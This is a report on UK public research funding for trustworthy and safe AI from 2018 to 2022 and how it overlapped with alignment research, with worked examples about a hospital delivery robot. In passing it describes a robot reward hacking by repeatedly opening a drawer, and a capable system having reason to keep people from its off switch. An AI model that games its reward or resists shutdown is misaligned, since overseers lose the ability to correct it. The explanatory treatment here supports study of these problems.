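# UK public research funding for trustworthy and reliable AI, 2018–2022, and its relation to alignment research

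## The public funders, the alignment researchers and what each meant by safe AI

Between 2018 and 2022, the British government funded three sets of university research on artificial intelligence that dealt partly with safety, reliability or trust: sixteen doctoral training centres, individual awards called the Turing AI Fellowships, and the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme. Meanwhile, a much smaller community, much of it privately funded, was working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Several of its main groups were in London, Oxford and Cambridge.

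Both sets of researchers wanted AI to be safe, but they meant somewhat different things by "safe" and got their funding through different routes.

### How public research money reaches a university

The Treasury divides tax revenue among government departments in spending reviews and yearly budgets. One of those departments passes a research budget to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), according to UKRI's *how we're funded and how we allocate our funding*. UKRI is a public body that began work in April 2018 and brought together seven research councils, the business funder Innovate UK, and Research England, which supports English universities. One of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran most of the programmes covered here.

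*Who are UK Research and Innovation and Research England?* (2019), a briefing on the University of Leeds's staff website, put UKRI's combined budget at more than £6 billion. UKRI's parent department was at first the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. It has changed twice, most recently in July 2026, when ministers broke up the science department and UKRI passed to a renamed business department.

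Universities receive this money as block grants and as competitive project grants. Research England and its counterparts in the other nations pay the block grants, mostly by formula, and each university decides how to spend its own. The research councils pay for particular projects, for which researchers compete. By UKRI's count, English universities received £2.3 billion in competitive project awards in 2021–22 and £2.1 billion from Research England. The three AI programmes were funded through competitions and were small by UKRI's standards. The whole TAS budget, spread over several years, equals about 2 per cent of the £1,514 million that UKRI spent on research and development grants in 2022–23 alone.

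Ministers do not choose the projects. The *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* includes the Haldane principle, which holds that decisions on individual proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, for instance by peer review. The principle leaves room to steer funding more broadly. UKRI runs some competitions that are open to any subject and others aimed at a government priority, for which officials set the theme before experts choose the winners. The wording of a call could therefore matter as much to an alignment researcher as the reviewers' opinions.

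EPSRC normally sends each proposal to outside experts, who score it against set criteria. According to UKRI's *What happens after you submit your proposal*, the council rejects a proposal at this stage if most reviewers are unsupportive. If enough reviewers support it, the applicants see the comments and may respond, and a panel then ranks it against the other surviving proposals. The panel compares the reviewers' reports and does not review the proposals again. Research quality always comes first, and national importance is "a major factor", according to UKRI's *Role of panel meetings in peer review*. Some themed calls ask for a short outline before the full proposal. Others use a "sandpit", a residential workshop of about five days where 20 to 30 participants devise projects and review one another's ideas on the spot.

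UKRI usually pays 80 per cent of a project's full economic cost, which applicants calculate to include buildings and staff time as well as travel and equipment. On a project with a full cost of £1 million, the university has to find the other £200,000, and it can use its block grant for that. *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) reports that universities actually recover only about 70 per cent on average. *As cross-subsidisation falters, the UK must rethink research funding*, an opinion article in Times Higher Education, gives 69 per cent, down from 74 per cent in 2018–19. A university that wins a machine learning grant therefore has to pay for part of the work itself, which is one reason why universities' priorities, as well as UKRI's, shaped what academics worked on.

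### What the public programmes meant by trustworthy, trusted and safe

The TAS programme used "autonomous system" to mean software or a machine that acts with little or no human supervision. One example would be a driverless robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. It calls lifts, steers round beds and visitors, and unlocks a drawer when a nurse presents a badge.

The robot is *trustworthy* if it deserves the hospital's confidence, and *trusted* if the staff actually have confidence in it. Either can occur without the other. Nurses may ignore a reliable robot and carry the medicines themselves, or they may hand controlled drugs to one that delivers every fiftieth load to the wrong ward. The programmes were concerned with both. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap that came out of a TAS workshop in September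 2021, calls a system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and reduce harmful ones. Its list of what this can depend on goes well beyond engineering and includes whether different users can understand the system, whether it resists attack, who regulates it, and how far its designers considered human values.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do. One line of it might read: whenever a person is within one metre, the robot's speed is at most half a metre per second. Engineers who want a computer to check the rule write it in a logic of time,

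□ (d < 1 → v ≤ 0.5),

where d is the distance to the nearest person, v is the speed, and □ means "at every moment". Computer scientists call this a safety property, because it rules out a bad event. A robot that never leaves its charging bay satisfies it perfectly. The specification therefore also needs a rule that something good eventually happens:

□ (loaded → ◇ delivered),

with ◇ meaning "at some later moment".

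*Formal verification* is a mathematical check that a model of the robot obeys such rules in every case the model covers. Suppose the model has 500 floor positions and four speeds, and records whether a person is near and whether the drawer is locked. That gives 500 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 8,000 possible states. A program called a model checker can work through all of them and either confirm the rule or produce a sequence of steps that breaks it. This is a much stronger result than testing provides, because testing only samples the cases. But it applies only to the model, so if the engineers left out wet floors, the proof doesn't cover them.

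*Robustness* is how well the robot keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or hostile, such as when low sun dazzles its camera or a visitor sticks a misleading sign on a door. *Assurance* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. The hospital's argument might combine the verification result, some months of supervised trials and a record of staff training. It would apply only to this building and this job, so moving the robot to the children's ward would require a new argument.

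King's College London's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* defines an AI system as safe when its makers can give some assurance that its behaviour is correct, and as trusted if the average user can have confidence in it and its decisions. The definition does not specify what "correct" means, which was the question alignment researchers usually started with.

### The alignment researchers around 2018

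*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) surveyed work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, and called it an "emerging field". The field's best-known list of problems was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It set out five research problems about accidents in machine learning, using a cleaning robot as its example, though the delivery robot illustrates them equally well.

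Most of these problems arise in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect the most numerical reward it can. Suppose the hospital's robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses one for each minute it takes. A clear five-minute route is worth 5 points. A four-minute route that clips a patient's drip stand is worth 6, because the reward includes no penalty for hitting the stand, so training favours the second route. The objective is misspecified, and the field calls the damage a negative side effect. The designers can add a penalty for hitting drip stands, but they would also have to account for wet floors, sleeping patients and fire doors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) makes this point with the field's stock example of a vase in the robot's path: a complex environment contains too many kinds of vase for anyone to write a penalty for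 each.

In *reward hacking*, a system finds a way to score points without doing its job. If a robot earns 10 points each time its drawer opens on the ward, it can earn 100 by opening and shutting the drawer ten times. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a system whose work takes too much time or money to check often, or is too complicated for a person to judge. A nurse can see whether one box arrived, but could not review a program that decides thousands of times a day which medicines the whole hospital buys, stores and moves.

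The last problem on the community's agenda, the "mesa-optimiser", came into focus slightly later, in 2019. A trained system may itself pursue a goal, and that goal may differ from the one its designers rewarded. For example, if every ward in the training hospital had a blue door, the robot could score well under a correct reward but learn to go to blue doors. In a new building, it might then navigate skilfully to a linen cupboard with a blue door. The training scores would not have revealed the problem. There was little evidence at that stage. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, thought the concept important for long-term research but added that its relevance to current practice was yet to be shown.

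Britain's largest industrial group working on these questions was the safety team at DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought in 2014. The team built a set of small simulated worlds for testing agents. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers really want. If the two are the same function and the agent still does badly, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ortega, Everitt and colleagues, 2017) classes the failure as a robustness problem. The dazzled camera is a failure of this kind. If the two differ, as they do in the case of the drip stand, it is a specification problem, and a better learner may only make matters worse.

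A year later the same laboratory published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan for creating agents that behave as the user intends. It proposed to stop writing reward functions by hand. Instead, people would give feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model would learn from the feedback to predict what they approve of, and the agent would train on that model's predictions. For tasks too hard for people to judge alone, agents trained earlier in this way would help people judge the next agent. The plan explicitly assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues did not promise success, and they set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

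The two main academic groups worked less on algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and by 2018 it had a programme on AI governance, which published its research agenda that year. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, founded in 2012, studied threats to human survival, including AI. It also did some technical work, contributing with its neighbour, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, to a workshop paper on which features of an AI system affect its safety. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* covered failures of design, specification or behaviour, but not misuse.

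Google funded DeepMind's team, while the academic groups relied on donors. The largest donor in the field was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), an American foundation that gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and gave money across the field. Elon Musk had donated $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity with much wider interests, had given £10 million to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge. Such foundations could fund a person or an institute once their own staff found the case convincing, without a themed call or a ranking panel. This made them quick, but it also gave a few people's judgement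 about long-term risk great influence over what was funded.

### Where the two meanings of safe agree, and where they part

If the delivery robot runs into a patient because low sun blinded its camera, both communities would call it unsafe and use similar tools to address the problem. Pushmeet Kohli, who led a research team at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to the alignment community, that robustness and reliability are as central to designing AI as staying up is to designing a bridge. Most TAS engineers could have said the same. Kohli's colleague Qin gave a talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, on making learned models satisfy desirable specifications. It appeared on the discussion forum of effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the private money. Leike and colleagues include formal verification among five ways to earn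 trust in an agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and theoretical guarantees.

The drip stand example is harder to classify. A verification engineer can correctly prove that the robot meets its specification, but if the specification never mentions drip stands, the robot can still knock one over. The public programmes did examine how to write specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues devote their whole roadmap to the difficulty, and one of their examples is the British Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. People interpret such a rule in context, but a machine needs it in some explicit form. DeepMind's researchers had met the same obstacle, but concluded that some intentions may have no precise formal statement and that a machine would have to learn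 them from feedback. Abeywickrama and colleagues wanted rigorous specifications, but put off the question of how to formalise them until people understood better what trustworthiness requires.

The shared vocabulary obscures some of these differences. Juric and colleagues classify technical safety research using a scheme from DeepMind's safety team, which includes three of the words defined above. In that scheme, specification means defining the system's purpose and robustness means withstanding disturbances, much as an engineer would expect. Assurance, however, means monitoring, understanding and controlling a system while it runs. For a British safety engineer, it mainly meant the argument made to justify a stated use, so two people could agree that a robot needed assurance and then do different work.

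The two groups differ most in how capable a system they have in mind. TAS researchers thought about systems used in particular settings, including vehicles, drones, robot swarms and diagnostic software. Leike and colleagues wanted techniques that would still work on agents with superhuman performance in many fields, and regarded anything else as a stopgap. The off switch is an example of the difference. On the delivery robot it is a red button, and the engineer's job is to make sure it works. But a robot earns no more points once it is switched off, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to use its skill to keep people away from the button. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* even defines AI safety as the study of long-term risks from AGI, which would exclude most of the TAS programme.

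In another respect, the public funders meant something broader by safe AI. The TAS programme's research questions included whether nurses feel able to rely on the robot, who is liable when it fails, and whether it treats patients decently. The DeepMind plan set most of these questions aside and considered one agent and one user.

Researchers still disagreed about how much of the older engineering applies to advanced AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) accepts that parts of software safety engineering apply but argues that those methods are not enough on their own. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan to combine monitoring, interpretability and other measures into "safety cases", the safety engineering term for written assurance arguments.

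### Five tests of overlap

A grant title containing "safe" or "trustworthy" is poor evidence that public money supported alignment research, because public funders and alignment researchers used such similar words. Five other kinds of evidence are better.

*People* overlap when someone who held a public award or trained in a publicly funded centre also worked in or with an alignment group. Being in the same university is not enough for two groups to count. *Problems* overlap when a public project addressed part of the alignment agenda, under whatever name. A study of how a robot might infer unstated wishes qualifies, but a proof that a gearbox controller never deadlocks does not. *Methods* overlap when a technique from one side was applied to the other's problems, as formal verification might be to a learned agent. *Money* overlaps when a UKRI grant paid for work that its authors present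 as alignment, or when a private alignment funder and a research council supported the same project.

Juric and colleagues searched three publication databases for papers up to 2019 and found that AI safety research had grown strongly since 2015. Most of the growth was in explainability and other topics with near-term uses, while reward hacking and the off-switch problem received little attention. They also warn that a considerable amount of interesting work was never peer reviewed and appeared only in preprints, blog posts and the comments beneath them, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, had decided not to publish most of their work. A count of journal articles would therefore miss part of the alignment community and make the two sides look further apart than they were.

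## Doctoral centres in AI, 2018–2019

The doctoral centres, the largest of the three programmes, began as a remedy for a shortage of skilled staff. In 2017 Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, an AI executive, reviewed for ministers how Britain could grow its AI industry. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists their eighteen proposals. The seventh was for government and universities to create at least 200 more PhD places in AI and keep raising the number each year. None of the proposals deals with making AI systems safe. The closest is for the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science, to develop a framework for explaining decisions made with AI.

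Ministers took up the PhD proposal in the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry that they announced on 26 April 2018 and valued at almost £1 billion. The government promised to build towards 200 additional studentships a year by 2020–21 and to support at least 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025. It set aside £100 million, which EPSRC would distribute through a competition for doctoral centres it was already running, and expected industry to add about £60 million.

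The case for the money was economic. Doctoral enrolments had nearly doubled between 2013 and 2015 but still came to fewer than 400, and one university was turning away 13 viable candidates for every master's place. Responsibility for ethics went mostly to a separate body, the £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018). Any proposal that the new students work on safety therefore probably had to come from the research councils or the bidding universities.

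### Sixteen centres and their cost

A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits a group of funded students each year and trains them together on one theme, whereas a PhD student elsewhere may know few people outside their supervisor's group. The Russell Group's *PhDs to embrace challenges with AI* (2019) reports that 48 institutions bid to host the AI centres. On 21 February 2019 UKRI announced the sixteen winning centres, at fourteen universities. Hall told Times Higher Education that the package, which also included fellowships and master's places, followed her recommendations well.

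UKRI contributed £100 million, partner organisations £78 million and the universities £23 million, according to the University of Bath (2019), one of the winners. The centres were to train 1,000 students over five years, so the public cost was £100,000 per student, or £25,000 for each year of a four-year PhD. Including the other two contributions brings the total to £201,000 per student, but that figure is less certain because partners could contribute in kind, and a placement or an engineer's time is hard to price. Some of the universities' share may also have been public money, since they receive block grants. If all of it was, the public cost rises to £123,000 per student.

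These are averages, and the centres differed in size. The University of Sheffield announced a little over £8 million for its centre from the three sources combined, while an even split would have given each centre about £12.6 million.

The official launch figures were 1,000 students over five years, but UKRI later described the first round as lasting eight years. Both are right if there were five yearly intakes, because students who start in the fifth year and take four years finish at the end of the eighth. UKRI put a further £117 million into a second round in 2023.

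The centres would fall short of the Sector Deal's target of at least 1,000 students at any one time. With 200 new students a year, each staying for four years, they would have about 800. The April 2018 press release had already given the target in a shorter form, as 1,000 government-funded PhDs by 2025, which five intakes of 200 could meet.

The government announced the centres again in October 2019, as part of a £370 million investment that also covered bioscience studentships. The notes to the announcement, *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare* (2019), list the same three contributions as in February, so the AI centres had received no new money.

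UKRI describes the centres as developing new AI methods and using AI in areas such as healthcare, climate change and new commercial opportunities. Their titles fit that description:

| Purpose, by title | Centres |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine (4) | AI-enabled Healthcare Systems (University College London); AI for Healthcare (Imperial); Biomedical AI (Edinburgh); AI for Medical Diagnosis and Care (Leeds) |
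| Language, speech and music (3) | Natural Language Processing (Edinburgh); Speech and Language Technologies (Sheffield); AI and Music (Queen Mary) |
| General methods, computing and hardware (3) | Foundational AI (University College London); AI, Machine Learning and Advanced Computing (Swansea); Machine Intelligence for Nano-electronic Devices and Systems (Southampton) |
| Environment (2) | Environmental Intelligence (Exeter); AI for the Study of Environmental Risks (Cambridge) |
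| Interaction between people and machines (2) | Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents (Glasgow); Interactive AI (Bristol) |
| Safety or accountability (2) | Safe and Trusted AI (King's with Imperial); Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (Bath) |

The risks in the Cambridge doctoral centre's title are environmental, and its students use AI to study them. These risks are unrelated to the risks from AI studied at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also in Cambridge.

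A centre can also have an interest in safety that its title doesn't show, and Bristol's is best counted as a partial case. In the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the centre's director, Peter Flach, calls good interaction between people and machines critical to making AI systems "safe, fair, and intelligible". The centre planned to train at least 50 students in designing systems that keep a person involved in decisions. Its main subject is interaction, and safety is an expected result of designing that interaction well.

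King's planned for about 65 students and Bath for at least 60. Together they account for one in eight of the programme's 1,000 students, or £12.5 million of UKRI's money at the average rate per student. A more generous count that includes all 50 of Bristol's students would raise the sum to £17.5 million, still less than a fifth of the programme's funding.

### The Safe and Trusted AI centre

King's College London ran its centre, STAI, with Imperial College London, and each student registered at their main supervisor's university. The centre's definition of "safe" hardly changed over the years, but its account of trust did. At the launch, King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) described trusted systems as ones that people can have confidence in, both in their decisions and in the reasons for them. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the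 next generation of experts* instead uses "trustworthy" and requires the user's confidence to be "well-placed".

With this small revision, nurses' misplaced confidence in an unreliable robot no longer counts as evidence of success, as it could have under the ambiguous first wording.

King's also chose a technical approach for the centre, promising at the launch to train students in "model-based" AI. Later descriptions use "symbolic" instead, in otherwise almost identical sentences. Both terms refer to systems that hold their knowledge as explicit statements and rules, which a person can read and a program can reason with. "Symbolic" was probably clearer, since many people in the field had come to use "model" to mean a trained neural network, which was close to the opposite of what King's meant.

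It was a bet because learned systems were producing the most celebrated results. The UK government's Sector Deal had showcased DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and a successor that taught itself to beat the original. King's and Imperial were strong in the older tradition and argued for it on the grounds that safety requires something people can inspect.

King's College London listed six research areas. Verification and testing was the most obviously relevant to safety. Logic provides ways to write down what a system knows so that it can draw conclusions. Planning means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a plan can be correct by construction if the planner uses only steps whose effects are already specified. In argumentation, a program sets out the reasons for and against a conclusion and works out which hold up, so that it can give a user the reasons as well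 as the answer. Norms and provenance covered rules for members of an organisation and records of where data came from. Human-oriented AI covered collaboration between people and machines.

This list covers more than the engineering of reliable devices. A hospital has norms that no one would think to put in a robot's reward function. According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, one student from the first cohort went on to publish on value alignment.

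The first students started four-year PhDs in September 2019. Sixty-five students over five cohorts is an average of 13 a year, and the recruitment notice that Meroño Peñuela (2021) circulated offered 12 funded places for September 2022. Besides their own projects, students took courses in technical methods, responsible research and innovation, and general skills such as public engagement. *PhD programme* (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI) also lists training in the philosophy and ethics of AI, a group project, a hackathon, a yearly retreat and a conference that the centre hosted.

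Companies helped design the training, set problems for the hackathon, sponsored individual projects and took students on placements. The centre reports more than £1 million of committed industry funding. Bristol had promises worth about £3 million from 23 partners, but its total includes contributions in kind, and the two figures may not cover the same things. Industry involvement gives students real problems to work on, but it probably also favours problems that companies already have over those that few of them worried about in 2019, such as an agent resisting being switched off.

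### Why explicit models can be checked

A model checker can handle the hospital robot's 8,000 states because there are few enough to visit and somebody wrote down what each one means. The model has an entry for "a person is near", so a rule about nearby people refers to something definite.

Suppose the robot instead steers by a neural network, which passes a camera image through layers of simple arithmetic to produce a speed. Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, often millions of them. Even a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits, so no computer can try them all.

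Researchers can pass a whole range of inputs through a network at once, but they lose precision. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. Two units each pass *x* on unchanged, and the output is the first unit minus the second, so it is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each unit finds that both lie between 0 and 1, and concludes that the output lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to be much use, and in a deep network the excess width tends to grow with every layer. Exact methods avoid this by working through the combinations of units that are switched on or off, but 300 such units may have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

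Defining what the rule means is a bigger difficulty than size. No pixel stands for "person", so an engineer cannot state the rule about people within one metre until someone has defined which images show a person that close. Engineers train a network for this job because nobody knows how to write that definition.

Proofs about large networks therefore tend to be local. A researcher might prove that, for one particular photograph of a corridor, no change of up to 1 per cent in any pixel alters the chosen speed. The proof does not apply to a photograph of a different corridor. Engineers can sometimes completely verify small networks whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed.

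The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI overstates its case when it says that solutions based on explicit models can be "guaranteed as safe and correct", because the guarantee covers only the model.

### Shielding a robot that learns

A preference for explicit models is compatible with using machine learning. One way to combine the two is a *shield*, a small explicit program between a learned controller and the robot's motors. It lets an action through only if the action cannot lead to a breach of a stated rule. An example is the delivery robot's earlier rule, □ (d < 1 → v ≤ 0.5), which limits the robot to half a metre per second when a person is less than a metre away.

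To build the shield, engineers need a model of the few things that matter to the rule. Suppose the robot can move at 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second. Once a second it can keep its speed or change it by 0.5, with immediate effect. A person straight ahead can stand still or come up to half a metre closer each second. If the engineers record distance in half-metre steps from 0 to 5 metres, with 5 also covering anything farther away, the model has 11 × 4 = 44 states.

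A computer first marks the four states that break the rule, in which the person is 0 or 0.5 metres away and the robot is moving at 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second. It then works backwards to find states that comply with the rule but may lead to a breach the robot cannot prevent. For example, when the person is 2 metres away, a robot moving at 1.5 can slow only to 1.0, so it covers a metre in the next second. If the person also comes half a metre closer, the gap is 0.5 metres and the robot is still moving at 1.0, which breaks the rule. The same can happen at that starting speed when the person is 1 or 1.5 metres away. Another round of the search finds no more such states, so seven states are forbidden and 37 are safe.

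The shield has to keep the robot out of all seven, so the robot may always choose 0 or 0.5, provided it can brake to that speed. It may choose 1.0 only if the person is at least 2.5 metres away, and 1.5 only if the person is at least 4.5 metres away.

Now let the robot travel at 1.0 towards a patient 4 metres away, who is walking towards it.

1. The controller has learned that delays cost points, and it selects 1.5. The gap would shrink to 2 metres, so the rule would still hold a second later. But 2 metres at top speed is a forbidden state, and the shield substitutes 1.0. The gap becomes 2.5 metres.
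2. The controller selects 1.5 again. The shield again substitutes 1.0, and the gap becomes 1 metre.
3. The controller selects 1.0. The shield cuts the speed to 0.5.

The robot obeyed the rule throughout, and nobody had to understand the network. The shield would have worked as well with any other controller, even one that chose speeds at random. Engineers can also leave the shield on during training, so that the robot tries only permitted actions.

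In the third second, however, the robot and the patient each move half a metre and collide. The shield worked as built, because the engineers had written a rule about speed near people but none about contact. They can't simply add a rule that the distance must always stay above zero. A person can walk into a parked robot, so the computer would find no safe state in this model. The engineers would need a more careful rule, perhaps that the robot must be stationary before any contact, and would then have to run the search again.

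The shield also depends on accurate distance measurements. If a learned vision system supplies them, safety again depends on a network that nobody could verify. If that system mistakes a patient on a trolley for furniture, the shield will approve full speed. A running child or a wet floor would also break the shield's assumptions about movement and braking.

The shield also does not make the robot useful or fix a bad objective. A controller that always selected 0 would pass every check, as would one that hacked its reward while moving at a safe speed.

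The number of states becomes a problem again as the model gets more detailed. If the engineers had to track ten people separately, their 44 states would become about 104 billion. Some methods avoid listing every state, but someone must still decide what belongs in the model. That is feasible for a robot in a corridor, but it is much less clear how anyone would do it for an agent that writes software or gives advice on any subject, which was closer to the kind of system alignment researchers had in mind.

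### Accountability at Bath

The University of Bath's centre in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) covered a range of topics rather than committing to one technique. ART-AI's *UKRI CDT in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI* lists subjects from robotics safety to public policy, and from probabilistic machine learning to symbolic AI. The centre was distinctive in setting out to recruit engineers, social scientists and policy specialists as well as computer scientists, and to have them work in mixed teams. Its director, Eamonn O'Neill, called the intended graduates "specialists with perspectives".

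The centre's more than 30 partners were as varied as its students and included Rolls-Royce, the Church of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms. The course was a four-year PhD with a taught component. *Accountable, Responsible and Transparent Artificial Intelligence*, from the graduate careers service Prospects, lists safety and trust in human-machine systems among the centre's themes, along with intelligibility, risk, policy-making and engineering applications.

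If a hospital delivery robot took a controlled drug to the wrong ward, a student at King's might try to prove that a corrected version could not repeat the error. A student at Bath might ask whether the hospital, the manufacturer or the nurse who loaded the drawer should be held responsible, and what records the robot would need to keep to settle the question. Alignment researchers also had reason to care about such records, because people cannot correct a system if they cannot reconstruct what it did. But most of Bath's themes assumed that a machine's owners could correct it once they knew what had gone wrong.

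## Turing AI Fellowships, 2019–2022

The Turing AI Fellowships funded researchers with a track record for up to five years each, with a budget for a team. Hall and Pesenti's review had recommended an international fellowship programme, and in the 2018 Budget ministers promised up to £50 million "to bring the best global researchers in AI to the UK", according to UKRI's *Turing Artificial Intelligence World-Leading Researcher Fellowships* (2021). The scheme was worth £46 million and had made 25 awards by the end of 2022.

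### Three tiers and their cost

On 24 October 2019, ministers announced the first five fellows, appointed by the Alan Turing Institute. The five shared £8.5 million, and the UK government offered another £37.5 million for later rounds, bringing the total to £46 million. EPSRC ran the later rounds and created two new tiers. Acceleration Fellowships were for mid-career researchers who might become world leaders in their subject by the end of the award. World-Leading Researcher Fellowships were for established world leaders, who would each use £3 million to £5 million to build a research centre.

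| Tier | Announced | Fellows | Public money | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing AI Fellows | October 2019 | 5 | £8.5 million | £1.7 million |
| Acceleration Fellows | November 2020 | 15 | £20 million, plus £2.3 million | £1.5 million |
| World-Leading Researcher Fellows | July 2021 | 5 | £18 million | £3.6 million |

The extra £2.3 million came from a separate mathematics fund because, according to UKRI, some Acceleration proposals clearly focused on fundamental mathematics. Without it, the three budgets total £46.5 million, close to the advertised figure.

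Partner organisations promised the Acceleration Fellows more than £10 million in cash and in kind. For the World-Leading Researcher Fellows, UKRI reported £15.7 million from 39 collaborators. Its figures for the individual projects add up to £14.0 million from partners, and to £17.4 million of public money instead of £18 million, so the totals are best taken as approximate. Partner support varied widely between fellows. Samuel Kaski at Manchester, who works on AI for drug design and medicine, had £6.4 million, and Michael Wooldridge at Oxford had £60,000.

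Universities also contributed money. Oxford gave each of its two fellows £300,000 from a central fund and £100,000 from their academic division, according to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*. Part of the money paid for a lecturer to take over Philip Torr's teaching.

EPSRC planned to make its decisions on the 2021 awards in May, and UKRI announced the five fellows on 30 July. The UK government's list of all the fellows, *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*, gives October 2021 as the award date. This is probably the start date, since the rules required every fellowship to start by 1 October.

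The Budget had referred to bringing researchers to Britain, but by 2021 the call was for "retention and international recruitment", and the scheme seems to have retained more researchers than it recruited from abroad. Torr and Wooldridge were already at Oxford, and Mirella Lapata already directed a doctoral centre at Edinburgh. Kaski combined his Manchester post with running the Finnish Centre for Artificial Intelligence. Zoubin Ghahramani held his Cambridge fellowship while continuing to work at Google, which the rules allowed as long as fellows spent an average of half their working time on the fellowship.

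UKRI opened a second call for World-Leading Researcher Fellows, with £20 million in funding, on 23 March 2022, according to the University of Southampton's *Second call for global AI leaders launched at AI UK*. The aim was to double their number from five to ten. The first two new fellowships were awarded in October 2023 and the other three in October 2024, so none of them counts among the 25. EPSRC later returned to the Budget's original purpose with the Turing AI Global Fellowships, which are worth £4.5 million each and open only to researchers outside the UK. The University of Cambridge's *Restricted call* set an internal deadline of January 2026 for these fellowships.

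### What the 25 awards were for

Six of the 25 project titles contain the word "safe", "robust", "resilient" or "trustworthy". The others sort roughly as follows:

| Subject, by title | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Title contains one of the four words (6) | Gal, Ghahramani, Torr, Tyukin, Weller, Wooldridge |
| General methods, computing and deployment (5) | Hurtado, Lawrence, Lehre, Montana, Nemeth |
| Language and reasoning (4) | Dalton, He, Lapata, Liakata |
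| Science and engineering (4) | Damoulas, Dodwell, Hernández Lobato, Scaife |
| Health and neurotechnology (3) | Coyle, Faisal, Yau |
| People working with AI (3) | Kaski, Santos-Rodriguez, Stein |

The figure of six comes from counting titles, and at least one of them is a false match. Wooldridge's project, the "Large Agent Collider", concerned simulations that represent a market or a supply chain as many separate decision-makers. His team had used such simulations to study flash crashes, which are sudden collapses in financial markets. He planned to work on how to calibrate and validate the simulations "so that we can have confidence in the predictions they make", he said in the University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows*. "Robust" in his title describes a sound simulation, whereas in Torr's it describes a neural network that withstands interference.

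The count also misses some projects. Kaski wanted AI systems to be able to help without first being given a detailed goal. Chemists already had programs that design molecules to fit a precise objective, but the objective is hard to write, and with an imperfect one the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want", according to UKRI's summary. This is the drip stand problem in a laboratory, though Kaski's title, "Human-AI Research Teams", does not indicate it. Raul Santos-Rodriguez at Bristol planned to let people shape a system's behaviour through feedback. This resembles DeepMind's reward modelling plan, but his users were intensive care clinicians rather than the supervisors of a superhuman agent.

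UKRI or the host university has published the value of four of the six awards. If Yarin Gal and Adrian Weller received the average for their tiers, the six awards together cost roughly £14 million, or £10.3 million without Wooldridge's. The lower figure is about a fifth of the scheme's public money. By comparison, the two doctoral centres with safety or accountability in their titles had one-eighth of the doctoral places.

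The 2021 call also made safety a secondary requirement for all fellows. The main requirement was to develop new methods and theory, but fellows were expected to address "ethics, robustness, fairness, security, auditability, and resilience" whatever their subject. Gal, Torr, Tyukin and Weller studied these topics directly, but a fellow could meet the requirement without doing so.

### Gal and uncertainty in deep learning

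A neural network that labels pictures attaches a number to each label, such as 97 per cent for "person". This number is an unreliable measure of confidence, because a network can produce 97 per cent for a picture unlike anything in its training data, where the figure means very little. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning, Gal's field at Oxford, look for better ways to measure a network's uncertainty.

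Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, the numbers used in the network's arithmetic. Many other sets would have fitted the training pictures about equally well, and some of them would give a different answer on a new picture. A Bayesian method gives each set a probability according to how well it fits the data and the modeller's starting assumptions, and averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

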